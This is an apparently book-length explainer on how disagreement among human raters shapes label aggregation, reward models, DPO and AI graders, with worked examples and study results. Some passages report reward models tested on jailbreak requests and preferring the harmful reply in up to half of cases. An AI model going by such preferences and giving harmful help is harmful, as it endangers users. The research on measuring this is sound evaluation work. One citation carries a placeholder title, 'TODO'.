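Differences in definition affect only the vote on the verdict. If Rater 3 decided that only safety mattered, the answers about accuracy and safety would stay the same, but the verdict would change to a pass by two votes to one. A vote on the verdict mixes disagreements about the reply with disagreements about the standard. When raters vote on each criterion separately, the developer sets the standard by choosing how to combine the votes, although raters may still interpret "safe" differently.

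### When the average is what the developer wants

In the examples so far, the target is a single quality, such as accuracy. Averaging across definitions is easier to defend when the target combines several people's judgments.

The clearest case is when a developer wants to know what a population thinks on average. Some versions of the jury theorem allow a different correct answer for each voter, such as the option that serves that voter's own interests. The best option for the group might then be the one that is right for most people, or the one with the highest total value to everyone. If half of a chatbot's users care only about accuracy and half only about warmth, R has the highest average value to them, and its average of 3.5 correctly measures that value.

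This defence requires the raters to resemble the users, including in the share who hold each definition. A pool in which 70% judge accuracy would again make P the winner, which would be wrong for these users. A score must also mean the same thing from one person to the next. If the warmth raters avoid extreme scores, they might give P, Q and R 2.5, 3.5 and 3.125 instead of 1, 5 and 3.5. With equal numbers of both kinds of rater, the averages become 3.75 for P, 2.25 for Q and 3.31 for R. P wins because the accuracy raters use more of the scale and so have more influence on the ranking.

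The developer must also want only the mean. Raters were deeply split on Q, but its average of 3 is the same as that of a reply everyone considered mediocre. Measuring the split takes more raters than most projects use. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Kohli trained models on the proportions of raters who chose each label, using between 3 and 100 raters per pair. With about ten raters per pair, the models predicted the proportions nearly as well as they ever would. They needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagreed about most. Kohli notes that the exact numbers will differ for other tasks.

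Averaging can also be right when the target has several parts and each rater sees one of them. A fair overall assessment of Lance and colleagues' graduate student, for example, might need the views of the class, the fellow students and the professor. In that case the developer doesn't need exactly the right weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that adding up relevant predictors with equal weights often works about as well as calculating the best weights from limited data, if each predictor points in the right direction.

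An equal average can track the target closely even when the true weights are somewhat unequal. Suppose accuracy and warmth are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the target is 60% accuracy and 40% warmth. An equal average correlates with that target at 0.98. The correlation falls to 0.86 if the true weights are 80% and 20%, and to 0.71 if only accuracy counts. So the argument works if the developer wants both qualities in roughly the proportions in which raters judge them. It also requires that one quality can compensate for the other. An equal average scores Q as highly as P, which makes no sense if an inaccurate reply is useless however warm it is.

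Finally, a developer may want a compromise. A company that can offer only one style of reply might reasonably choose R, which nobody likes best but neither group scores below 3.5, while P and Q each get a 1 from half the raters. The compromise is fair only if both groups have a legitimate claim to influence the result, and raters who misread the instructions don't have one. The developer also needs scores that record how strongly raters feel, which a choice between two replies doesn't show.

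Some disputes have no middle position. Psychiatrists A and C, for example, disagree over whether chatbots must remind users that they are AI, and a reply either contains the reminder or doesn't. If A gives a reply a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average of 3 doesn't correspond to a position between theirs.

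## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Reward models usually learn from choices between two replies, and pooling choices doesn't work like averaging scores. The choices can depend on hidden context, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, or a passing mood. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a reward model trained on such choices ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023).

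### Ranking replies by Borda count

For a set of n replies, the Borda count of reply a is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of choices in which raters pick a over b, and a reply's comparison with itself counts as one half.

The proof starts from how training works. When the training program raises a reply's score slightly, the penalty for each of its pairs changes at a rate equal to the predicted chance that the reply wins, minus the share of choices it really won. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero for every reply, so

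$$\sum_b \mathrm{logistic}(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

Each reply's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins, though the two can differ on individual pairs. Since all replies are compared against the same set of scores, a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the reply with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

The result holds when there is unlimited data, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each reply any score. It holds even if the raters have different standards or their choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

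Suppose 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean thorough and rank three replies in the order A, B, C. The other 40% take it to mean easy to follow and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins and what the best-fitting reward model predicts.

| Comparison | Actual share of choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

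A's win rates add up to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6), B's to 1.4 (0.4 + 1.0) and C's to 0.4. B therefore gets the highest score, 0.31 above A, although most raters prefer A to B. The model's predicted win rates are wrong for every pair, but they add up to the correct total for each reply.

B is a defensible winner because every rater ranks it first or second. But the developer never chose this voting rule. If the target is thoroughness, A should have won, and more labels from the same raters wouldn't correct the result.

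The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. If the developer draws the replies for each comparison at random, with A and B equally common, B comes first only when C makes up more than 20% of the draws.

Raters can exploit this rule. If the 60% who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is well known for rewarding such misreporting, although a rater would need some idea of how others were voting to exploit it.

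### How choices lose the strength of preferences

Choices between pairs of replies don't record how strongly raters prefer one to the other. In the previous section's example, half the raters judged accuracy and half judged warmth, and reply R had the highest average score, 3.5 against 3.0 for P and Q. If the same raters instead choose between pairs, always picking the reply they score higher, every comparison splits evenly and the three replies tie. If even a slight majority judges accuracy, P wins. The choices don't show that warmth raters prefer R to P more strongly than accuracy raters prefer P to R.

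Pooled comparisons can hide which of two replies has the higher average value. Suppose all raters value the first reply at 0, while half value the second at 3 and half value it at −1. The second reply is better on average, at 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse, at −1. Raters split 50–50 in both cases, so no method can tell the cases apart from the choices alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one point of value when the chatbot includes the information, while the other 20% each gain ten points. Including it adds an average of 1.2 points per user, but answers that include it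 lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

The Borda count works like an average of each reply's position across raters' rankings. This limits the influence of strong preferences, which disadvantages the low-income students but can help when a few raters have extreme views. It also removes the advantage, described in the previous section, that raters gained by using more of the scale.

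The researchers found that the ranking does match average value when hidden context adds a random amount to each reply's value, independently and with the same distribution for every reply. Ordinary noise can meet this condition, and differences in rater severity cancel out when a rater compares two replies. Different task definitions generally don't meet it. For example, a very long reply may gain a lot from raters who want detail and lose a lot from those who want brevity, while a medium-length reply varies little. The rankings may still match in such cases, but they aren't guaranteed to.

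To check the theory, the researchers simulated options with values between 0 and 1. Each option above 0.8 had an equal chance of being worth double its usual value or nothing, so its average value was unchanged. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which scores these risky options about the same as safe options worth half as much.

### Labels collected under two criteria

The same researchers also studied a real dataset with two task definitions. Anthropic had asked raters to judge some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and developers often train on both sets together. In the original data, the request usually showed which criterion applied, because the harmlessness set consisted mainly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that reward models could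 no longer use the request to identify the criterion.

Researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful reply.

| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
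| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. Nobody had decided that this was the right balance between the two criteria. The experiment doesn't isolate the Borda result, since many other ways of combining the labels would also have produced a model between the two extremes. It also exaggerates how hidden the criterion was in the original data, where the request often revealed it. The relabeling added noise because GPT-3.5 agreed with human labels on the same criterion only 63% of the time.

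### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model but has the same problem. It treats the chatbot itself as a source of scores:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the chance that the trained chatbot writes reply y, π_start(y) is the chance before training, and β controls how far training may move the chatbot from its starting behavior. A reply scores well if training has made it more likely. DPO fits these scores to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in reward model training.

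*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward model's scores rank replies by Borda count, with each rival weighted by how often it appears in the comparisons. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, describes the increase in a reply's probability as proportional to its Borda count, but the proof establishes only the order. The chapter also warns that real projects may oversample long or controversial replies, or have different raters judge different pairs, which changes whose preferences count and which rivals each reply is compared with.

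Small changes in sampling can reverse the learned ranking of two replies. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of users disagree about which of two replies is better, and raising the share of a third reply in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but come first in the learned ranking, although they win only 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others.

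To see how often sampling matters outside such examples, the researchers used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much political groups valued each answer option, then varied how often the options would appear in comparisons. Most Borda rankings were stable, but the ranking could change for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). These figures depend on a model of how people choose, and they concern survey answers, so they don't show how often the ranking of chatbot replies would change.

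### Why anonymous choices cannot reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that a chatbot serving everyone should normally aim for the average value across types of user. They accept that this is a policy choice, and that a developer might give disadvantaged people more weight. But even a developer who wants the average can't learn it from anonymous choices.

In the examples with a 50–50 split, raters always chose the reply they valued more. Real raters waver, and they should waver less when they care more, so the frequency of their choices might seem to reveal how strongly they feel. It does for one person, but not for a mixture of people. Suppose raters choose reply A over reply B 54.4% of the time. There are at least two possible explanations:

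- All the raters are alike, and each picks A 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A leads by 0.18 points.
- 60% of raters pick A 90% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 1% of the time. A leads by 2.2 points in the first group and trails by 4.6 in the second, so B is better by 0.52 points on average.

The two cases produce identical data but opposite answers. This problem provably arises for any model in which the chance of a choice varies smoothly with the strength of the preference.

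Knowing which labels came from the same person helps distinguish the two explanations. If each rater chose between A and B twice, independently, 30% would pick A both times under the first explanation and 49% under the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much people differ, then correct DPO for those differences. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the trained system closer to the best one for the average user.

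A developer who knows every rater's type can do better by having one rater of each type label every pair. Suppose the two groups in the second explanation are equally large. The two raters both pick A 0.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.01) and both pick B 9.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.99), so when they agree, they choose B eleven times as often as A. The natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.4, which equals the sum of B's leads in the two groups (4.6 − 2.2). Half of that is B's average lead.

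The method ignores every pair on which the representatives disagree, which is 89% of the data in this example. With more than three types, this waste is provably unavoidable if the developer wants to train the chatbot directly and be sure of reaching the right average. The developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the labels but takes more compute.

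Researchers tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Compared with ordinary training on pooled labels, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so a real project would also have to pay for the labels it discarded.

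### What a third option adds

A "no preference" button gives information that repeat labels can't. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares situations that all look like an even split when raters have to choose. The table assumes that raters without a preference pick at random and that no rater remembers their first answer.

| What lies behind a 50–50 split | Raters who reverse their choice when asked again | Raters who would press "no preference" |
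|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the replies | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups with settled views | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

When raters waver, more labels can reveal a slight overall preference. When raters form two settled groups, they may need different chatbots or a clearer question. When raters have no preference, their labels mostly add noise. Repeat labels identify the settled groups, and the button identifies the raters with no preference. In simulations, only a combination of the two reliably distinguished all three situations. Neither explains why settled groups differ, which could be because they define the task differently or have different values or tastes.

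Some datasets already contain ties, but developers often drop them before training, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) adapt the Bradley-Terry model to use ties. They call labels with ties "ternary preferences", a term other researchers use for choices among three replies.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that asking raters to pick the best of three replies can reveal groups that pairwise choices hide. Suppose half the raters give a long reply 2 points, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, and the other half reverse those scores. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, just as it would if all the raters chose at random. When they choose among all three, the long and short replies each win about 44% of the time and the medium one 12%, whereas random choice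 would give each a third.

If the replies are varied enough, choices among three or more of them can reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population, even if each rater makes only one choice and remains anonymous. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns choices between two replies. Recovering the mix also requires the extra assumption that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Under the same assumption, a developer could instead collect many pairwise choices from identified raters, but would need at least as many varied pairs from each as there are features.

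Three-way choices brought a modest practical gain over pairs when Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases that might describe them. With three-way choices, the trained models predicted both opposite groups' preferences correctly 58.4% of the time, up from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs. Accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. When each user's true group was known during training, accuracy reached 71% to 77%.

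### Contested pairs in real data

In theory, a reward model can reflect an even split among raters by giving both replies the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this with real raters' labels. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label separately. They measured each model's confidence in the reply it scored higher, from 0.5 for a toss-up to 1 for certainty.

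| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Each reply had a rater who significantly preferred it | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

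On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones, which isn't surprising because those labels don't record which pairs were contested. Training on all the labels keeps that information, but it lowered the model's confidence on every pair instead of on contested pairs in particular. The models did recognise ties to some extent, so they had learned something about close comparisons. A reward model may be confident about contested pairs because the two replies often differ in obvious ways, such as length.

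HelpSteer2 showed a difference in the expected direction, but it was too small to be useful. When the researchers tried to identify contested pairs by looking for small gaps between scores, the Bradley-Terry models reached only 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Reward models that output a distribution instead of a single score did better. The result for single scores may not hold for larger models or datasets, since the reward models tested were small and learned from about 10,000 pairs.

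AI judges that compare chatbots behaved similarly. A judge using instructions from the Arena Hard benchmark picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When raters disagreed about whether complying with a request or refusing it was better, the judge chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot that consistently refuses such requests would therefore lose points even though raters disagree about whether refusing is worse.

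Choosing a single winner can also hide agreement. For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian raters judged AI replies to 107 requests on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each request had three replies, and three raters marked each reply as acceptable or not. For 85 requests (79%), at least two replies had majority support, and for 44 (41%), at least two replies tied for most accepted.

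One request was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a reply with practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. Keeping only the most popular reply would discard the second one, along with any reply that everyone rejected.

Chua and colleagues interpret the extra replies as reflecting different valid points of view. The 79% figure is weak evidence for that. Raters accepted 65% of the replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of requests would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, but the researchers present only a few examples. The study does show that raters often find several replies acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

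### From scores to a chatbot's behaviour

A forced choice doesn't necessarily remove the losing reply from a chatbot's repertoire, because a reward model scores every reply and may score two good ones almost equally. How much a small difference matters depends on the next stage of training. In theory, the best chatbot under the usual training objective writes each reply with a probability proportional to

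$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If two replies have equal scores, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But in the example of replies A, B and C, B scored 0.31 more than A. If β is 0.1, training makes B about 21 times as likely relative to A as it was before, although 60% of raters prefer A. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, at least if training reaches this theoretical optimum.

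None of these studies tested that effect by training a chatbot on real raters' conflicting labels and examining what it wrote. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models, Zhang and colleagues tested reward models and AI judges, and Chua and colleagues trained no models. Shirali and colleagues and Chidambaram and colleagues trained language models directly, but they used simulated users and measured how the models ranked existing texts.

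Pooling could harm deployed chatbots more or less than the theory suggests. A long conversation may reveal what the user wants, so less context is hidden. Developers also combine human choices with written rules and AI feedback, which could correct the effects of pooling or add new ones. They rarely publish labels with rater identities, so outsiders can't check which groups disagreed.

A direct test would need two groups of raters with known, different definitions of a good reply. Researchers could train one chatbot on each group's labels and a third on the pooled labels, all from the same starting model, and have both groups judge the results on new requests. They could then repeat the pooled training with the same raters but a different mix of replies in the comparisons. If the Borda result also holds for the chatbot's behaviour, changing the mix should sometimes change which group the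 chatbot satisfies.

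## Agreeing on one definition, or keeping several apart

To avoid training on a mixture of definitions, a developer can try to get raters to agree on one, so that averaging their labels makes sense again. This costs less, but somebody has to choose the definition. Alternatively, the developer can let raters keep their own definitions and record which one each label uses, which postpones the choice but takes more data.

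### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone collecting labels should choose in advance between two approaches. Under the descriptive approach, raters give their own opinions, and the labels work like a detailed survey. Under the prescriptive approach, raters apply the developer's written standard, even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that must enforce a content policy needs prescriptive ones. They say that most projects had chosen neither approach, so the labels neither captured the range of opinion nor followed one rule consistently.

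To illustrate the contrast, one experiment randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
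| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. It is low in the descriptive and control groups because most labels fell into one category, so two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on about two-thirds of the posts.

Members of the control group had a definition and were told to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The short definition was apparently so incomplete that raters relied on their own views. A developer who explains "helpful" to raters in one sentence may therefore be getting descriptive labels without knowing it.

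The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show that the prescriptive group understood the guidelines as their writers intended. Writing guidelines that cover most cases is also hard work. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

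### Training raters on scored examples

Examples can teach a standard that is hard to put into words. Frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for job appraisal in the early 1980s, relies on examples. The trainer explains the dimensions of performance and what good and bad work look like on each. The raters then score a fictional employee, compare their scores with those the trainer considers correct, and discuss the differences.

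Two meta-analyses estimated how much the training improves accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found an improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found 0.50. Both effect sizes are given in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the older estimate and 69% by the newer one.

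Roch and colleagues found that the training improved some measures of accuracy more than others. One of the most improved was Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores for different employees and experts' scores for the same employees. A correlation doesn't depend on a rater's overall severity, so the training seems to change how raters order employees as well as how harshly they score them. This would happen if the training changed how raters define the task.

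But "accuracy" in these studies means closeness to the experts' scores. A rater who becomes more accurate has moved towards the experts' definition, including any mistakes in it. If the experts give too little credit for helping colleagues, the training will teach raters to do the same.

Warning raters about common errors, such as halo and leniency, is less reliable. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that this training makes the errors less common but can also make scores less accurate, perhaps because raters learn what to avoid but not what to look for. In their own experiments, with 85 students and 42 employees, they compared several courses. Raters came closest to the experts' scores for an office worker's tasks after a course that combined a shared standard, practice in observation and warnings about errors. They did better than raters who had learned only the dimensions and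 the shared standard. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, so this ranking is uncertain.

A developer could adapt the training to chatbots by scoring a set of replies in advance and explaining each score to raters. For example, the developer might give the advice about the withheld deposit a low score and explain that the chatbot should have asked where the user lives. Raters could then apply the same reasoning to a question the guidelines don't cover, such as one about employment law.

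Training doesn't remove every difference, and some may be useful. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees with patients, notes that assessors develop different definitions of competence over years of their own practice. An expert in patient-centred interviewing may concentrate on how a trainee talks to patients and ignore the rest of the visit. The overall score would then be lopsided, but the expert may be the best person to judge the interviewing.

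### Discussing and settling disputed labels

Raters can also deal with disagreements as they arise, commonly by labeling an item independently and then discussing it if their labels differ. If one rater points out a false statement that another missed, the second rater's change of label is a correction. But a rater may also give in about what "helpful" should mean, out of politeness or because a colleague is more senior. The researchers who studied the three psychiatrists worried about this kind of conformity when they considered longer calibration sessions. The final labels look the same in both cases, so the developer should keep the original labels and ask raters why they changed them.

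In adjudication, another person, often an expert, decides the label when raters disagree. This gives the adjudicator's definition a lot of influence. Suppose 70% of raters share the adjudicator's definition and 30% use another, nobody makes mistakes, and the two definitions give opposite answers for a certain reply. Two randomly chosen raters will both use the adjudicator's definition 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. The adjudicator settles those disagreements, so the final label follows the adjudicator's definition 91% of the time. With a majority vote of three raters, that figure would be 78%.

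The other 9% never reach the adjudicator because the two raters agreed. The developer can find such cases by sending the adjudicator a random sample of undisputed items. Correcting labels one by one also does not fix the cause of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues argue that disagreement under the prescriptive approach should prompt the developer to find out whether raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

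*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) turned this search for gaps into a procedure. Several raters first label each item without detailed guidelines. If they disagree, they explain their labels, read each other's explanations, and sort the disputed items into groups of similar cases. The developer then decides how to label each group. With the bird photographs described earlier, the raters might have produced one group of grebes and another of geese, and the developer could have chosen one label for each group.

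Chang and colleagues note that screening out poor raters doesn't help when the guidelines are incomplete, and can penalise honest work. Their procedure costs more than ordinary labelling, but the groups can be reused. A developer who later wanted to find waterbirds instead of ducks could change the decisions on grebes and geese without collecting new labels.

Revolt can't reveal an assumption that all the raters share, such as the assumption that longer replies are more helpful. A developer can look for shared assumptions by writing a few test items, such as a long reply with no useful content, and checking whether raters label them as intended.

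### Whether the developer may impose a definition

All these methods raise agreement partly by getting some raters to give up their own definitions. This makes the labels more reliable, but the higher agreement doesn't show that they are more valid. The kappa of 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' study, for example, isn't evidence that their guidelines were better than others they could have written. With a much narrower definition of hate speech, their raters might have agreed just as well and labelled many posts differently.

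Defenders of a single definition reply that a developer who has a rule is entitled to have raters apply it. A company that bans its chatbot from recommending shares needs to know whether a reply recommends shares, and raters can answer that question even if they think the ban is silly. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so other people can review and challenge it. A mixture of unstated definitions also imposes a standard on the model, but one that nobody can inspect.

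This reply works only if the developer has a rule. A company that has decided only that outputs should be "helpful" may end up with the first trainer's interpretation of the word. Labels made under a developer's rule also aren't evidence of what users want, even if the developer has the right to set that rule. If trained raters prefer a company's new chatbot, this shows that it follows the company's standard better, but users may still like the old one more. Röttger and colleagues also warn that people who write guidelines may disregard minority views if they leave the affected groups out of the process.

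Outsiders can review a standard only if the company publishes it, and published standards vary in how closely they guide a rater. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 specify how many points a reply loses for being in the wrong language. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Oesterling and colleagues cite both as examples of documents defining harmful output, but a rater who had only the Model Spec or the constitution would still have to decide what score a borderline reply deserves.

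### Separate questions and declared frameworks

Developers can ask raters to score each criterion separately, then choose the weights themselves. In the earlier example of accuracy and warmth, which reply won depended on the mix of raters. If every rater scores both qualities, a medical company could give accuracy most of the weight, and a company that makes companion chatbots could use the same scores but give more weight to warmth.

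The raters have more questions to answer, and the halo effect may still link their answers. They can also interpret each criterion differently. The HealthBench physicians often disagreed even though each question concerned a single written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the few worst criteria would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced slightly more disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

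The theme with the most disagreement, at 30%, was whether the AI sought more context from the user. The two raters of the deposit advice disagreed about this too. A narrower question may not resolve their dispute, because they would agree that the chatbot didn't ask where the user lived but still disagree about whether it should have.

Another option is framework declaration, in which raters say which definition they used. A rater of the deposit advice might choose between "I judged whether the user could act on it" and "I judged whether it would be right wherever the user lives". The definition is then no longer hidden context, so a reward model can take it as an input and learn a separate score for each definition.

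Raters often have limited knowledge of their own reasons, so their declarations may be inaccurate. A menu of frameworks might also suggest a reason to a rater who didn't have one. The developer should therefore check declarations against behaviour, for instance with the earlier test of adding the user's location to the request. Specific declarations, such as psychiatrist C's rule about AI reminders, are easier to check than broad ones such as "I put safety first".

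### Choosing a jury

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. Gordon and colleagues built on this idea in 2022 with jury learning. As Röttger and colleagues describe it, the developer specifies the characteristics of a group of raters, and the system predicts how that group would judge a piece of content. For example, a developer might ask for a jury of 12 in which half the members belong to the group that a post insults. The system selects modelled raters who fit the description, predicts each one's label, and combines the predictions.

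Who sits on the jury can change the verdict. Suppose 80% of the group a post insults would call it toxic, as would 30% of everyone else. If the group makes up a tenth of the raters, 35% of all raters would call the post toxic, and a majority vote would label it non-toxic. On a jury split equally between the group and everyone else, the expected share is 55%. Gordon and colleagues found that the juries practitioners chose changed 14% of the system's classifications.

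Jury learning doesn't remove the need for a judgment about whose views should count, but the developer has to make that judgment openly.

Choosing jurors by age, sex or profession may not be a good way to choose a definition. In the appraisal studies, managers' backgrounds were only weakly related to the weight they gave each kind of behaviour, and the schools of thought among essay raters didn't appear to match their professions. A developer who wants jurors with a particular standard could infer raters' rules from their past labels, for instance with annotator policy models, and select jurors by those rules.

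The method needs data that many projects don't have. An ID for each rater is enough to model individuals, but choosing a jury by ethnicity or religion means collecting and protecting sensitive personal information. Röttger and colleagues also estimate that a representative picture of a population's views requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and they cite a toxicity study that recruited 641 people but covered only 15 texts. Most projects can't collect that many labels, so they have to assume that raters in the same group judge alike. The predictions for a rater who has labelled few items then reflect the group more than that person.

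### Reward models that output a distribution

A developer who doesn't know who gave each label can still train a reward model to show how much opinions of a reply vary. Instead of one score, the model gives each reply an average score μ and a spread σ. If the scores follow independent normal distributions, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

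Suppose reply A's average score is one point higher than reply B's. Raters choose A 92% of the time if both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time if both are 2. An ordinary reward model would have to explain the 64% with a smaller gap between the scores. A distributional model can explain it with disagreement, but it needs comparisons of both replies with other replies to distinguish the two explanations.

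Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on every rater's label instead of the majority label. They used AUROC to measure how well the models identified contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The distributional models scored 0.16 higher than ordinary reward models.

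The ordinary Bradley-Terry models had scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so the improvement brings the figure to between 0.60 and 0.65. A model at that level would still put the two pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. That may be good enough to decide which items to send to extra raters, but a developer couldn't rely on it to certify that people agree about a reply. Zhang and colleagues also propose removing contested items from benchmarks. In one existing benchmark, they found items on which an AI judge penalised chatbots for refusing an unsafe request or asking what an unclear one meant.

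Siththaranjan and colleagues, who call their version distributional preference learning, used the distribution to make a reward model more cautious. Their ordinary model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, preferred the harmful reply in 25% of jailbreaks. With a distributional model, they ranked replies by a score near the bottom of each reply's range instead of by the average. A reply that some raters would strongly reject then ranks low, even if others like it. Distributional models ranked this way preferred the harmful reply in 20% of jailbreaks in one version and 13% in another. Agreement with raters on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

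When the same distributional models ranked replies by their averages, they ranked the harmful reply higher in 30% to 32% of jailbreaks, which is worse than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from ranking cautiously, which the distribution made possible. Ranking cautiously also weights raters, because it gives the most critical ones something close to a veto. That is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but on the question about gold and silver necklaces it would penalise any reply whose length some people disliked.

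A wide spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, because it could come from two groups with settled definitions or from people who waver. These models usually learn from anonymous choices between two replies, so the limits described earlier still apply, and their estimated averages may be wrong.

### Giving AI graders one written rubric

AI graders might avoid these difficulties, since they can all receive the same rubric and never get tired. The AI models that Oesterling and colleagues compared disagreed on 10% to 20% of safety labels, but that isn't a fair test of the idea. The prompt asked only whether a text was safe or unsafe and contained no written policy, so each model had to supply its own definition. The models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen3-8b, were also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

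Graders with written criteria still disagree. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made 2,793 paired judgments about whether research reports by three AI systems met specific criteria. They agreed 78.5% of the time (kappa = 0.53). They agreed most about the weakest system (kappa = 0.65) and least about the strongest (kappa = 0.40). This is a problem for developers who use such grades to improve a model that is already good.

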